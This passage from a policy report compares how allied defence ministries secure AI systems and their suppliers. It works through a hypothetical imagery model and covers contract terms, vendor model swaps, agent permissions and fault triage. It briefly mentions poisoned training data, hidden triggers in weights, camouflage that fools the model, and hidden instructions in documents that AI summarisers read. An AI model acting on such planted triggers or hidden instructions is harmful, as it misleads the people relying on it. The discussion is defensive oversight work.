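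Government security policy directs departments to apply the manual, which is not itself a law. The Australian Department of Defence also has its own security framework. Its *DSPF 16 Defence Industry Security Program* (2026) covers suppliers and refers to a separate part of the framework on assessing and authorising systems.

Companies that need access to classified defence work generally have to join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP). Members must meet Maturity Level 2 of the Essential Eight, a set of Australian security measures that includes patching, multi-factor authentication and backups. Assessors checked only four of the eight until 15 November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Important Cyber Update*.

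A company can be a member before it has finished this work. The Australian Department of Defence's *Before applying* describes a conditional route for companies that have not completed their Essential Eight plan, and a 12-month extension for some existing members. Before giving a new member a model's weights, a buyer should ask which measures are still missing.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers AI from research to disposal. It requires a named official, the Accountable Officer, to document and accept each technology's risks, limitations and controls. When a system passes from the buyers to the unit that will use it, the department must record who takes over that responsibility.

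The policy's one-sentence security principle requires AI to perform reliably in well-defined uses, "with resilience to change or interference", and requires the team to plan for failure. Painting a truck to fool an imagery model could reasonably count as interference, but the policy doesn't name any attacks or set any tests, so two Accountable Officers could accept very different evidence for the same model.

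### Japan

Japan's defence plans of December 2022 included a Risk Management Framework for the Ministry of Defense's own systems, under which officials keep assessing risks after a system enters service. The ministry drew up a separate cybersecurity standard for defence suppliers in March 2022. According to the ministry's overview, *防衛産業サイバーセキュリティ基準について* (2024), the standard's controls are at the same level as those of SP 800-171. The standard applies to every company that handles protected information, including subcontractors, and covers keeping intruders out, detecting attacks and rebuilding systems afterwards.

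Japan differs most from the American system in how it checks compliance. Its standard is an annex to a contract clause, the Ministry of Defense's *装備品等及び役務の調達における情報セキュリティの確保に関する特約条項* (2026). Under the clause, a supplier must write a security policy, rules and procedures, and have the ministry confirm them and any later changes before they are made. If the ministry has already confirmed identical documents for another contract, the supplier only has to notify the ministry.

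This avoids repeated work and helps a company find gaps in its rules early. An American contractor can give itself a wrong score and keep it for years, as LOGZONE did. But good written rules do not prove that staff follow them, so a buyer of sensitive AI should also ask for technical tests.

The Japanese clause protects only information that the ministry has designated, while the American definition can cover weights that a contractor develops even if nobody has marked them. A Japanese buyer should therefore designate the training images and the weights separately, and do so again if the supplier retrains the model on more sensitive data.

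Japan's defence minister announced guidelines on AI in defence research on 6 June 2025 (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). Under the guidelines, project teams classify the equipment, review it against law and policy, and then review it technically (Japan Ministry of Defense, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*). The guidelines aim to keep research consistent with international law and to give industry partners more predictability (Japan Ministry of Defense, English summary, 2025).

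The guidelines implement a July 2024 ministry policy and are not a statute or a contract clause. Current research includes AI for unmanned aircraft, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), so a Japanese project to put the imagery model on a drone would probably need the reviews. The guidelines cover research and development, so it is less clear that they would apply if Japan bought the finished model from abroad.

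### South Korea

South Korea built its own version of the Risk Management Framework (RMF), called K-RMF, largely because of its alliance with the United States. The United States had asked allies whose weapons connect to American ones to apply the RMF, according to *국방 RMF 연구 사례 분석*, a 2023 research review. South Korea could not copy the RMF directly because its procurement system and required security levels are different, so it used the American process and SP 800-37 as models.

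The ministry developed K-RMF in 2020, tried it on some existing command systems and began formal use in July 2023, according to a master's thesis at Ajou University, *K-RMF 조기 정착을 위한 방위사업제도 통합 및 개선방안 연구* (2025). The 2023 review forecast full application only in 2026, so a project team should confirm whether K-RMF already applies to its type of system.

K-RMF is based on a ministry directive. According to the thesis, the directive fits poorly with the older defence procurement rules, and the procurement agency and the military services lack experience with it. Choi (2023), in *국내 무기체계 소프트웨어 산출물의 RMF 적용 방안 연구*, proposed using the software documents that weapons programmes already produce as evidence for K-RMF, so that an AI supplier would not have to describe the same safeguards twice.

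The United States has since announced a successor to the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which South Korea adapted. Genians calls this a generational transition in *K-RMF and the Global Transition in Defense Cybersecurity Frameworks* (2026), but it sells security products for such frameworks. South Korea has little reason to redo its adaptation yet, because the successor does not appear to have legally replaced the RMF.

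Supplier security in South Korea depends mainly on rules for protecting defence technology, under which the government inspects companies. Korean researchers have studied whether to introduce a scheme like CMMC, because exporters to the United States may need it. On 31 July 2026 the government disbanded its Defense Counterintelligence Command and divided its work among several agencies, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Republic of Korea Has Completed the Reorganization of Its Military Counterintelligence* (2026). Suppliers that dealt with the command should check which agency is now responsible for them.

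South Korea does not appear to have published binding security rules for military AI. Its general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts certain AI used only for defence or national security.

### Whether one country's check counts in another

In May 2024 Canada asked DoD to arrange mutual recognition of CPCSC and CMMC certificates, as Inside Cybersecurity's *Canadian government urges DOD to establish reciprocity* (2024) reported. The final CMMC rule does not allow mutual recognition agreements with other countries, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada. Canadian officials feared that companies would lose interest in CPCSC if they had to pay for both certificates.

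In the other direction, Canada may accept a valid CMMC certificate case by case, after confirming that the assessment covered the right systems, and can still check individual controls. Canada follows Revision 3 of SP 800-171 while CMMC follows Revision 2, so the Government of Canada oversimplifies when it tells suppliers that the two countries use "the same technical controls". Crowell & Moring's *Canadian CMMC?* calls the differences significant and mutual recognition unfeasible for now. DoD's task force has discussed moving CMMC to Revision 3, which would remove this obstacle but not the ban in the CMMC rule.

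The American suspension of outside assessments also makes it harder for Canada to accept CMMC results. Canada could accept a self-assessed CMMC result for its Level 1 with little difficulty, because that level is itself a self-assessment. At Level 2, Canada would be asking its own companies to pay for an outside assessor while accepting self-assessments from their American competitors.

Some Canadian officials suggested seeking agreements with Britain, Australia and New Zealand instead, though one warned that the programmes differ too much. An agreement with Britain looks easiest, because the Ministry of Defence has already compared its supplier standard with Revision 3. An agreement with Australia would be harder, because the Essential Eight covers far less than Canada's Level 2 but sets its own detailed tests.

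K-RMF should give American officials evidence about whole systems in a familiar form. No public agreement appears to require them to accept a South Korean authorisation, so they would still have to judge the risk of connecting a Korean system to their own.

### Selling one model to three allies

Suppose the company that built the imagery model for DoD now offers it to Canada, Australia and Japan. It has a self-assessed CMMC Level 2 status and a full set of test results. Once it has cleared US export controls, it could re-use some of its work:

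| Work | Canada | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of company security | Re-use if Canada agrees | New Essential Eight evidence | New documents for the ministry to confirm |
| Evidence on system controls | Mostly re-use, with Canadian additions | Rearrange to fit the manual | Adapt to the ministry's process |
| Training-data records and hashes | Re-use | Re-use | Re-use |
| Tests with disguised vehicles | Repeat for local conditions | Repeat for local conditions | Repeat for local conditions |

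For Canada's Level 1, the company would probably find it quicker to complete the 13-control self-assessment than to ask officials to accept its CMMC result. In Australia, it would probably apply for DISP membership through a local subsidiary. For Japan, it could base its policies on its existing SP 800-171 security plan, but would have to wait for the ministry to confirm them.

The company can give all three customers the same training data records because their models were trained on the same data. Test results are harder to transfer, because a model that recognises a painted truck in one landscape may miss it in Canadian snow, and each customer may face different vehicles. The company can still reuse its test method and software, which would make each new round of testing cheaper.

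The company can reuse less if each customer retrains the model on its own secret images. It would then have three sets of weights, each with its own classification, and could not move an improvement from one to another without permission. It should keep the original version separate so that it has a common baseline to support.

### The rules compared

| Country or body | Who authorises a system | What binds suppliers | Who checks suppliers | Is an AI-specific security text mandatory? |
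|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Operational authority, with advice from a central security office | Contract clauses, including a CPCSC level | The company at Level 1; outside bodies and government later | Apparently not |
| Australia | Authorising officer | DISP membership and contracts | The Department of Defence | Yes, but only one general principle |
| Japan | Ministry of Defense, under its own risk framework | Contract clause and attached standard | The ministry, which confirms security documents | Apparently not; the AI guidelines cover research |
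| South Korea | Military authorities, under K-RMF | Technology protection rules and contracts | Government inspectors | Apparently not |
| United States | Authorising official | DFARS clauses | Mostly the company; government assesses some | Partly, for autonomous weapons and AI-written code |
| United Kingdom | Senior responsible owner accepts the risk | DEFCON 658 and Defence Standard 05-138 | The company, MOD auditors and, increasingly, outside certifiers | Yes, JSP 936 for MOD teams |
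| NATO | Operational authority, after accreditation | Security directives and contracts | The buyer and the accreditation authority | Apparently not |

The last column has the largest gaps. Only the British directive requires teams across defence to analyse both misleading input and poisoned data, and it sets no pass mark. In most of the other systems, a test with disguised trucks happens only if an official requests it or a contract requires it. A buyer elsewhere could copy the British requirement into a contract and add a minimum number of tests.

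The allies use similar standards but check compliance differently. The United States, Canada and Japan all base supplier security on SP 800-171, but the United States now relies mostly on self-assessment, Canada plans to use outside assessors, and Japan confirms documents itself. Each has already invested in its own method, which makes a common certificate difficult. Testing AI models against attacks is a better place to start, because most of these governments have not yet settled on a required test. If they agreed now on a shared format for test reports, a Canadian official could read an Australian report and ask only for the extra tests that Canadian conditions require.

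## How duties divide among developers, operators and buyers

US rules divide the duties for an AI system among the buyer, the developer, the system owner (the DoD office responsible for the system), the authorising official and the operator. The rules are fairly clear about who approves and monitors a system, but most of the developer's duties depend on the contract.

### The imagery system from tender to retirement

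| Stage | Who acts | What they produce | Who answers if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | Buyer | Security requirements and a list of evidence to deliver | Buyer |
| Development | Developer | Records of the data and model, test results | Developer, if the contract requires them |
| Preparation for approval | System owner | Security plan and list of remaining weaknesses | System owner |
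| Authorisation | Authorising official | Signed decision | Authorising official |
| Operation | Operator | Logs, performance figures, incident reports | System owner, who could lose the ATO |
| Retirement | System owner and developer | Proof of destruction | System owner, and the developer for its own copies |

DoD wants AI teams to begin a data security plan before they buy anything and to put cybersecurity standards into the contract. It also tells its organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organisation that will use the system. A buyer who does not ask for records of the training data may have to pay extra for them later, or may find that they no longer exist.

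The buyer must also withhold some data from the contractor for testing. DoDM 5000.101, a DoD testing manual, requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a framework for programme managers prepared for the Naval Postgraduate School. For the imagery system, the buyer should set aside a few thousand frames before giving the rest to the contractor. If the contractor receives them all, nobody can be sure that the model wasn't trained on the test data.

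DoD gives seven groups roles in protecting the data and the model during development. For example, data engineers prepare the data, cybersecurity teams assess who can access it, and data owners decide who should have access. The list does not expressly assign anyone to check labels, so all seven groups could do their work and still miss a bribed employee at the labelling firm. The contract should name who checks the labels.

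After training, the data scientists and the cybersecurity team add the model's test results to the authorisation package. If the package contains no tests with disguised vehicles, an authorising official who approves the system anyway accepts the risk of not knowing how the model handles such vehicles.

Under the testing manual, the programme manager must have a process for detecting and responding to changes in performance after deployment. DoD expects its Chief Digital and AI Office and system owners to set the thresholds. The imagery system's owner should set one without waiting for a department-wide figure, and could start with a maximum share of missed trucks in a monthly sample.

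When DoD retires a system in a cloud, it disposes of the stored data by destroying the encryption keys, which makes every copy encrypted with those keys unreadable. This doesn't affect a copy on the contractor's training cluster, so the contract should require the contractor to delete that copy and document the deletion.

### The Naval Postgraduate School framework

Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, argues that DoD has plenty of orders about speed and security but few procedures for carrying them out. He proposes a binding instruction that would make two documents standard contract deliverables: a Model Card, which describes a model and its known weaknesses, and a Data Card, which does the same for its data. Both would go into an AI bill of materials that accompanies a model whenever one military service passes it to another:

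- the Model Card
- the Data Card
- a history of how the developer trained the model
- a list of pre-trained components, with their origins and licences
- a list of software libraries
- the results of adversarial tests
- the government's rights in each component

A commercial licence may restrict a model to one programme, so a naval unit could find the imagery model technically suitable but have no right to use it. Courtney wants future contracts to include a "Joint Deployment Rights" clause, which would let any part of DoD use, modify, test and redeploy the model.

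He would also match the checks to the risk. Office tools such as chatbots would go through automated certification in 72 hours. Models that support a mission, including aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Weapons and targeting systems would need the full testing process. The imagery model belongs in the middle group, but it would need full testing if its flags went to a weapon.

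This would be much faster than a typical authorisation today, which Courtney says takes three to six months or more. The lowest tier looks too relaxed, though, because it includes tools that summarise documents, and these are particularly exposed to instructions hidden in the documents. Courtney also wants adversarial testing to be compulsory in every AI programme, which would help if the testers finished before the 72 hours began.

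Courtney makes a persuasive case for compulsory testing. DoD's operational tests are separate from the new AI security rules, so a model could pass the tests and still be easy to attack. However, his framework is only a proposal. He gives no cost estimates, which he acknowledges as a limitation, and he expects the services to resist a joint certification board.

### A vendor changes the model behind an interface

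Suppose the contractor hosts the imagery model, and DoD's software sends it frames through an interface. The contractor then substitutes a compressed version that is cheaper to run. The new version does slightly better on ordinary frames but misses more trucks under camouflage nets, and nothing on the analysts' screens shows the change.

NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, bans unannounced changes like this one, but it is an order to agencies, so the contract has to impose the ban on the supplier. Once the system owner knows about the new version, DoD's rules for changes to an authorised system apply.

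The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, has written a clause on these duties for large language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking. Suppliers must report within seven days any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate.

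That would be too weak for the imagery system, even if the clause covered image models. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so the buyer gets no advance warning. A contractor that looked only at the average score might never identify a problem. A military contract should require approval before any new version goes live. The operator can also rerun a fixed set of frames every week, because an unexpected score could reveal an unreported change.

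Buying through a middleman makes this harder. If another company retires the underlying model, GSA requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice that one version of Claude Sonnet would retire on 30 November 2026. That may be enough time to assess a replacement model on an authorised host, but not to authorise a new system at the pace Courtney describes.

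### An integrator fine-tunes a model with no responsible vendor

An integrator is a company that assembles a product from other companies' components. If an integrator downloads an open-weight vision model, trains it further on frames from drone video and sells the result to DoD, the model's original publisher has no contract with anyone in the project and has no duty to fix the model if it has a flaw.

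The system owner has to get the model's history from the integrator for the authorisation package. The integrator can document its own training but may know little about how the publisher trained the model. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that routine fine-tuning obscures where a model came from and that even forensic analysis of the weights may not reveal its origin.

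Software companies therefore asked GSA not to make contractors pass duties up to such publishers. ACT (2026), a trade association, wanted an exemption for open-weight developers that host no service, and the contractors' association PSC (2026) called the proposed obligations unworkable. GSA largely agreed, and its final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, which publishers of downloadable weights normally do not. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

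This is sensible, because the integrator chose the model and is the company being paid. GSA does not require contractors to pass its foreign-control rules down for fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but it makes no such exception for models whose weights alone are public.

No general rule requires the integrator to maintain the publisher's part of the model, so the contract must require it. If researchers publish a new way to fool the original model, the contract should give the integrator a fixed number of days to test the military version and then retrain or replace it. The buyer should also check the model's licence, since the licences of some popular models prohibit government use.

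### A unit adds an AI agent to an authorised system

Suppose the unit that runs the imagery system adds an agent that reads the flags and requests a drone for a second look. The system already has an ATO, and the commander assumes it covers the agent.

Written rules settle most of this case. The team must assess the agent, and the authorising official decides whether the authorisation to operate (ATO) covers it. It probably doesn't, because an incorrect flag, which used to waste an analyst's time, could now divert an aircraft. The connection to the drone's tasking system needs a separate agreement.

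The rules are less specific about what the agent may do once it is running. DoD's guide recommends limiting the kinds of transactions each account can carry out, including accounts used by software. The unit should therefore give the agent its own account, let it request flights but not approve them, and deny it access to the weights. It should record these limits in the security plan.

If a company supplies the agent, the contract must give the buyer access to its logs. GSA's clause requires a summary of the agent's recorded actions, the sources it consulted and any access by human reviewers. Suppliers must provide this only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions, so a buyer should examine an actual summary during a trial. GSA also warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

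### A fault that could be an attack or an error

An imagery model may suddenly stop flagging a particular kind of truck for several reasons. Snow may have changed how the trucks look, or the latest retraining may have gone wrong. The adversary may have found a paint pattern that hides the trucks from the model, or someone may have altered the model's weights.

Responsibility depends on the cause. The programme manager deals with poor performance, and the monitoring provider deals with intrusions into the DoD system. If someone has broken into the contractor's own network and compromised defence information, the contractor must report it within 72 hours. None of these duties clearly covers painted trucks, because nobody has entered a network and the provider sees only ordinary traffic. No public DoD rule appears to specify who must decide which process to start.

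The contract and the security plan should require everyone to treat an unexplained fault as a suspected attack until somebody rules that out. Retraining the model immediately could destroy the evidence, so the operator would first save the affected frames, the logs and a copy of the current weights. The contractor would then help with two checks.

First, they compare the hash of the weights with that of the approved version. A mismatch suggests tampering or an unauthorised update. If the hashes match, they run the previous version of the model on the same frames. If that version finds the trucks, the retraining probably caused the failure, through a mistake or poisoned data. If it misses them too, the trucks or their surroundings have probably changed, and an analyst can look for snow or paint.

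### Terms worth writing into the contract

GSA's clause is a useful starting point even where it does not apply. The right-hand column adapts it to the imagery system.

| Term | GSA clause for language models | Stronger term for a military buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Reasonable efforts to provide the successor alongside the old model for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Approval first, with the old model available until tests finish |
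| Testing | Government may run automated benchmarks on the system as deployed | Named adversarial tests, repeated after each change |
| Logs | Summary of an agent's recorded actions | Full query logs, sent to the monitoring provider |
| Government data | Service providers get access only as far as the contract requires | No use of frames, flags or analysts' corrections to train models for others |
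| Incidents | Notice of a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Notice of unexplained model faults as well |
| Exit | Deletion of data, fine-tuned weights and copies, with a written record | Delivery of the weights before deletion |

Phrases such as "reasonable efforts" allow a supplier to fail without breaching the contract. A buyer that cannot do without the model should ask for a firm commitment. It should also prepare its own tests before signing, so that it doesn't spend most of the evaluation period deciding what to test.

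The data terms should cover usage records as well as the frames. GSA now defines "government usage context" as records that reveal, through the government's use of the model, how the government works. A log of which roads analysts searched each night could expose an operation even if it contained no pictures. The Business Software Alliance wanted to let suppliers improve their products with usage data, inputs and outputs. That would be dangerous here, though it may be reasonable for a public-facing chatbot.

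How well an exit clause works also depends on the system's design. In January 2026 DoD told programmes to require open interfaces that let another company connect its software without the main contractor's help. Without such interfaces, the government could own a copy of the imagery model's weights and still have to rebuild the system around a replacement. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Military buyers should copy that provision too, because a click-through licence could otherwise override the terms they negotiated.

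### Trade secrets and the right to inspect

Vendors object that terms like these expose trade secrets and deter firms from government work. The Business Software Alliance argued that GSA's draft would give the government ownership of fine-tuning that also improves a company's commercial product. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warns defence contractors that they will need to protect their models and trade secrets while meeting DoD's demands for open interfaces and data sharing. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, predicted that burdensome terms would drive companies away, "leaving Government less, not more, secure".

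These forecasts come from companies that would bear the costs, and there appears to be no public count of firms that have left because of GSA's clause. GSA still made concessions. Its June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause caps what a contractor can owe for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the order. But an industry group said in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that several parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of government work.

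Buyers reply that nobody can properly accept a risk they cannot inspect. DoD's guide reflects this view. It treats openness about how a model was developed and trained as what allows an authorising official to accept the risk of using it.

The buyers have the better argument on testing, because DoD can give the imagery model pictures of disguised trucks and count its mistakes without seeing the weights or learning how the vendor built it. The contract can forbid DoD from using the model's answers to train a substitute, which the vendor might reasonably worry about.

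Training records are harder to obtain, because they may reveal methods that a competitor would pay for. But tests alone may never find a hidden trigger, so an official has good reason to want the records too. One compromise is to let a government assessor read them at the vendor's office and report only the conclusions.

The vendors' best point is that an integrator cannot disclose what the original developer never told it. No contract term can fix that, so the system owner should list the missing evidence as a weakness in the plan of action. The authorising official might accept that weakness in a chatbot that drafts routine letters. For a model that helps analysts find enemy vehicles, the buyer should look for a supplier that can provide the evidence.
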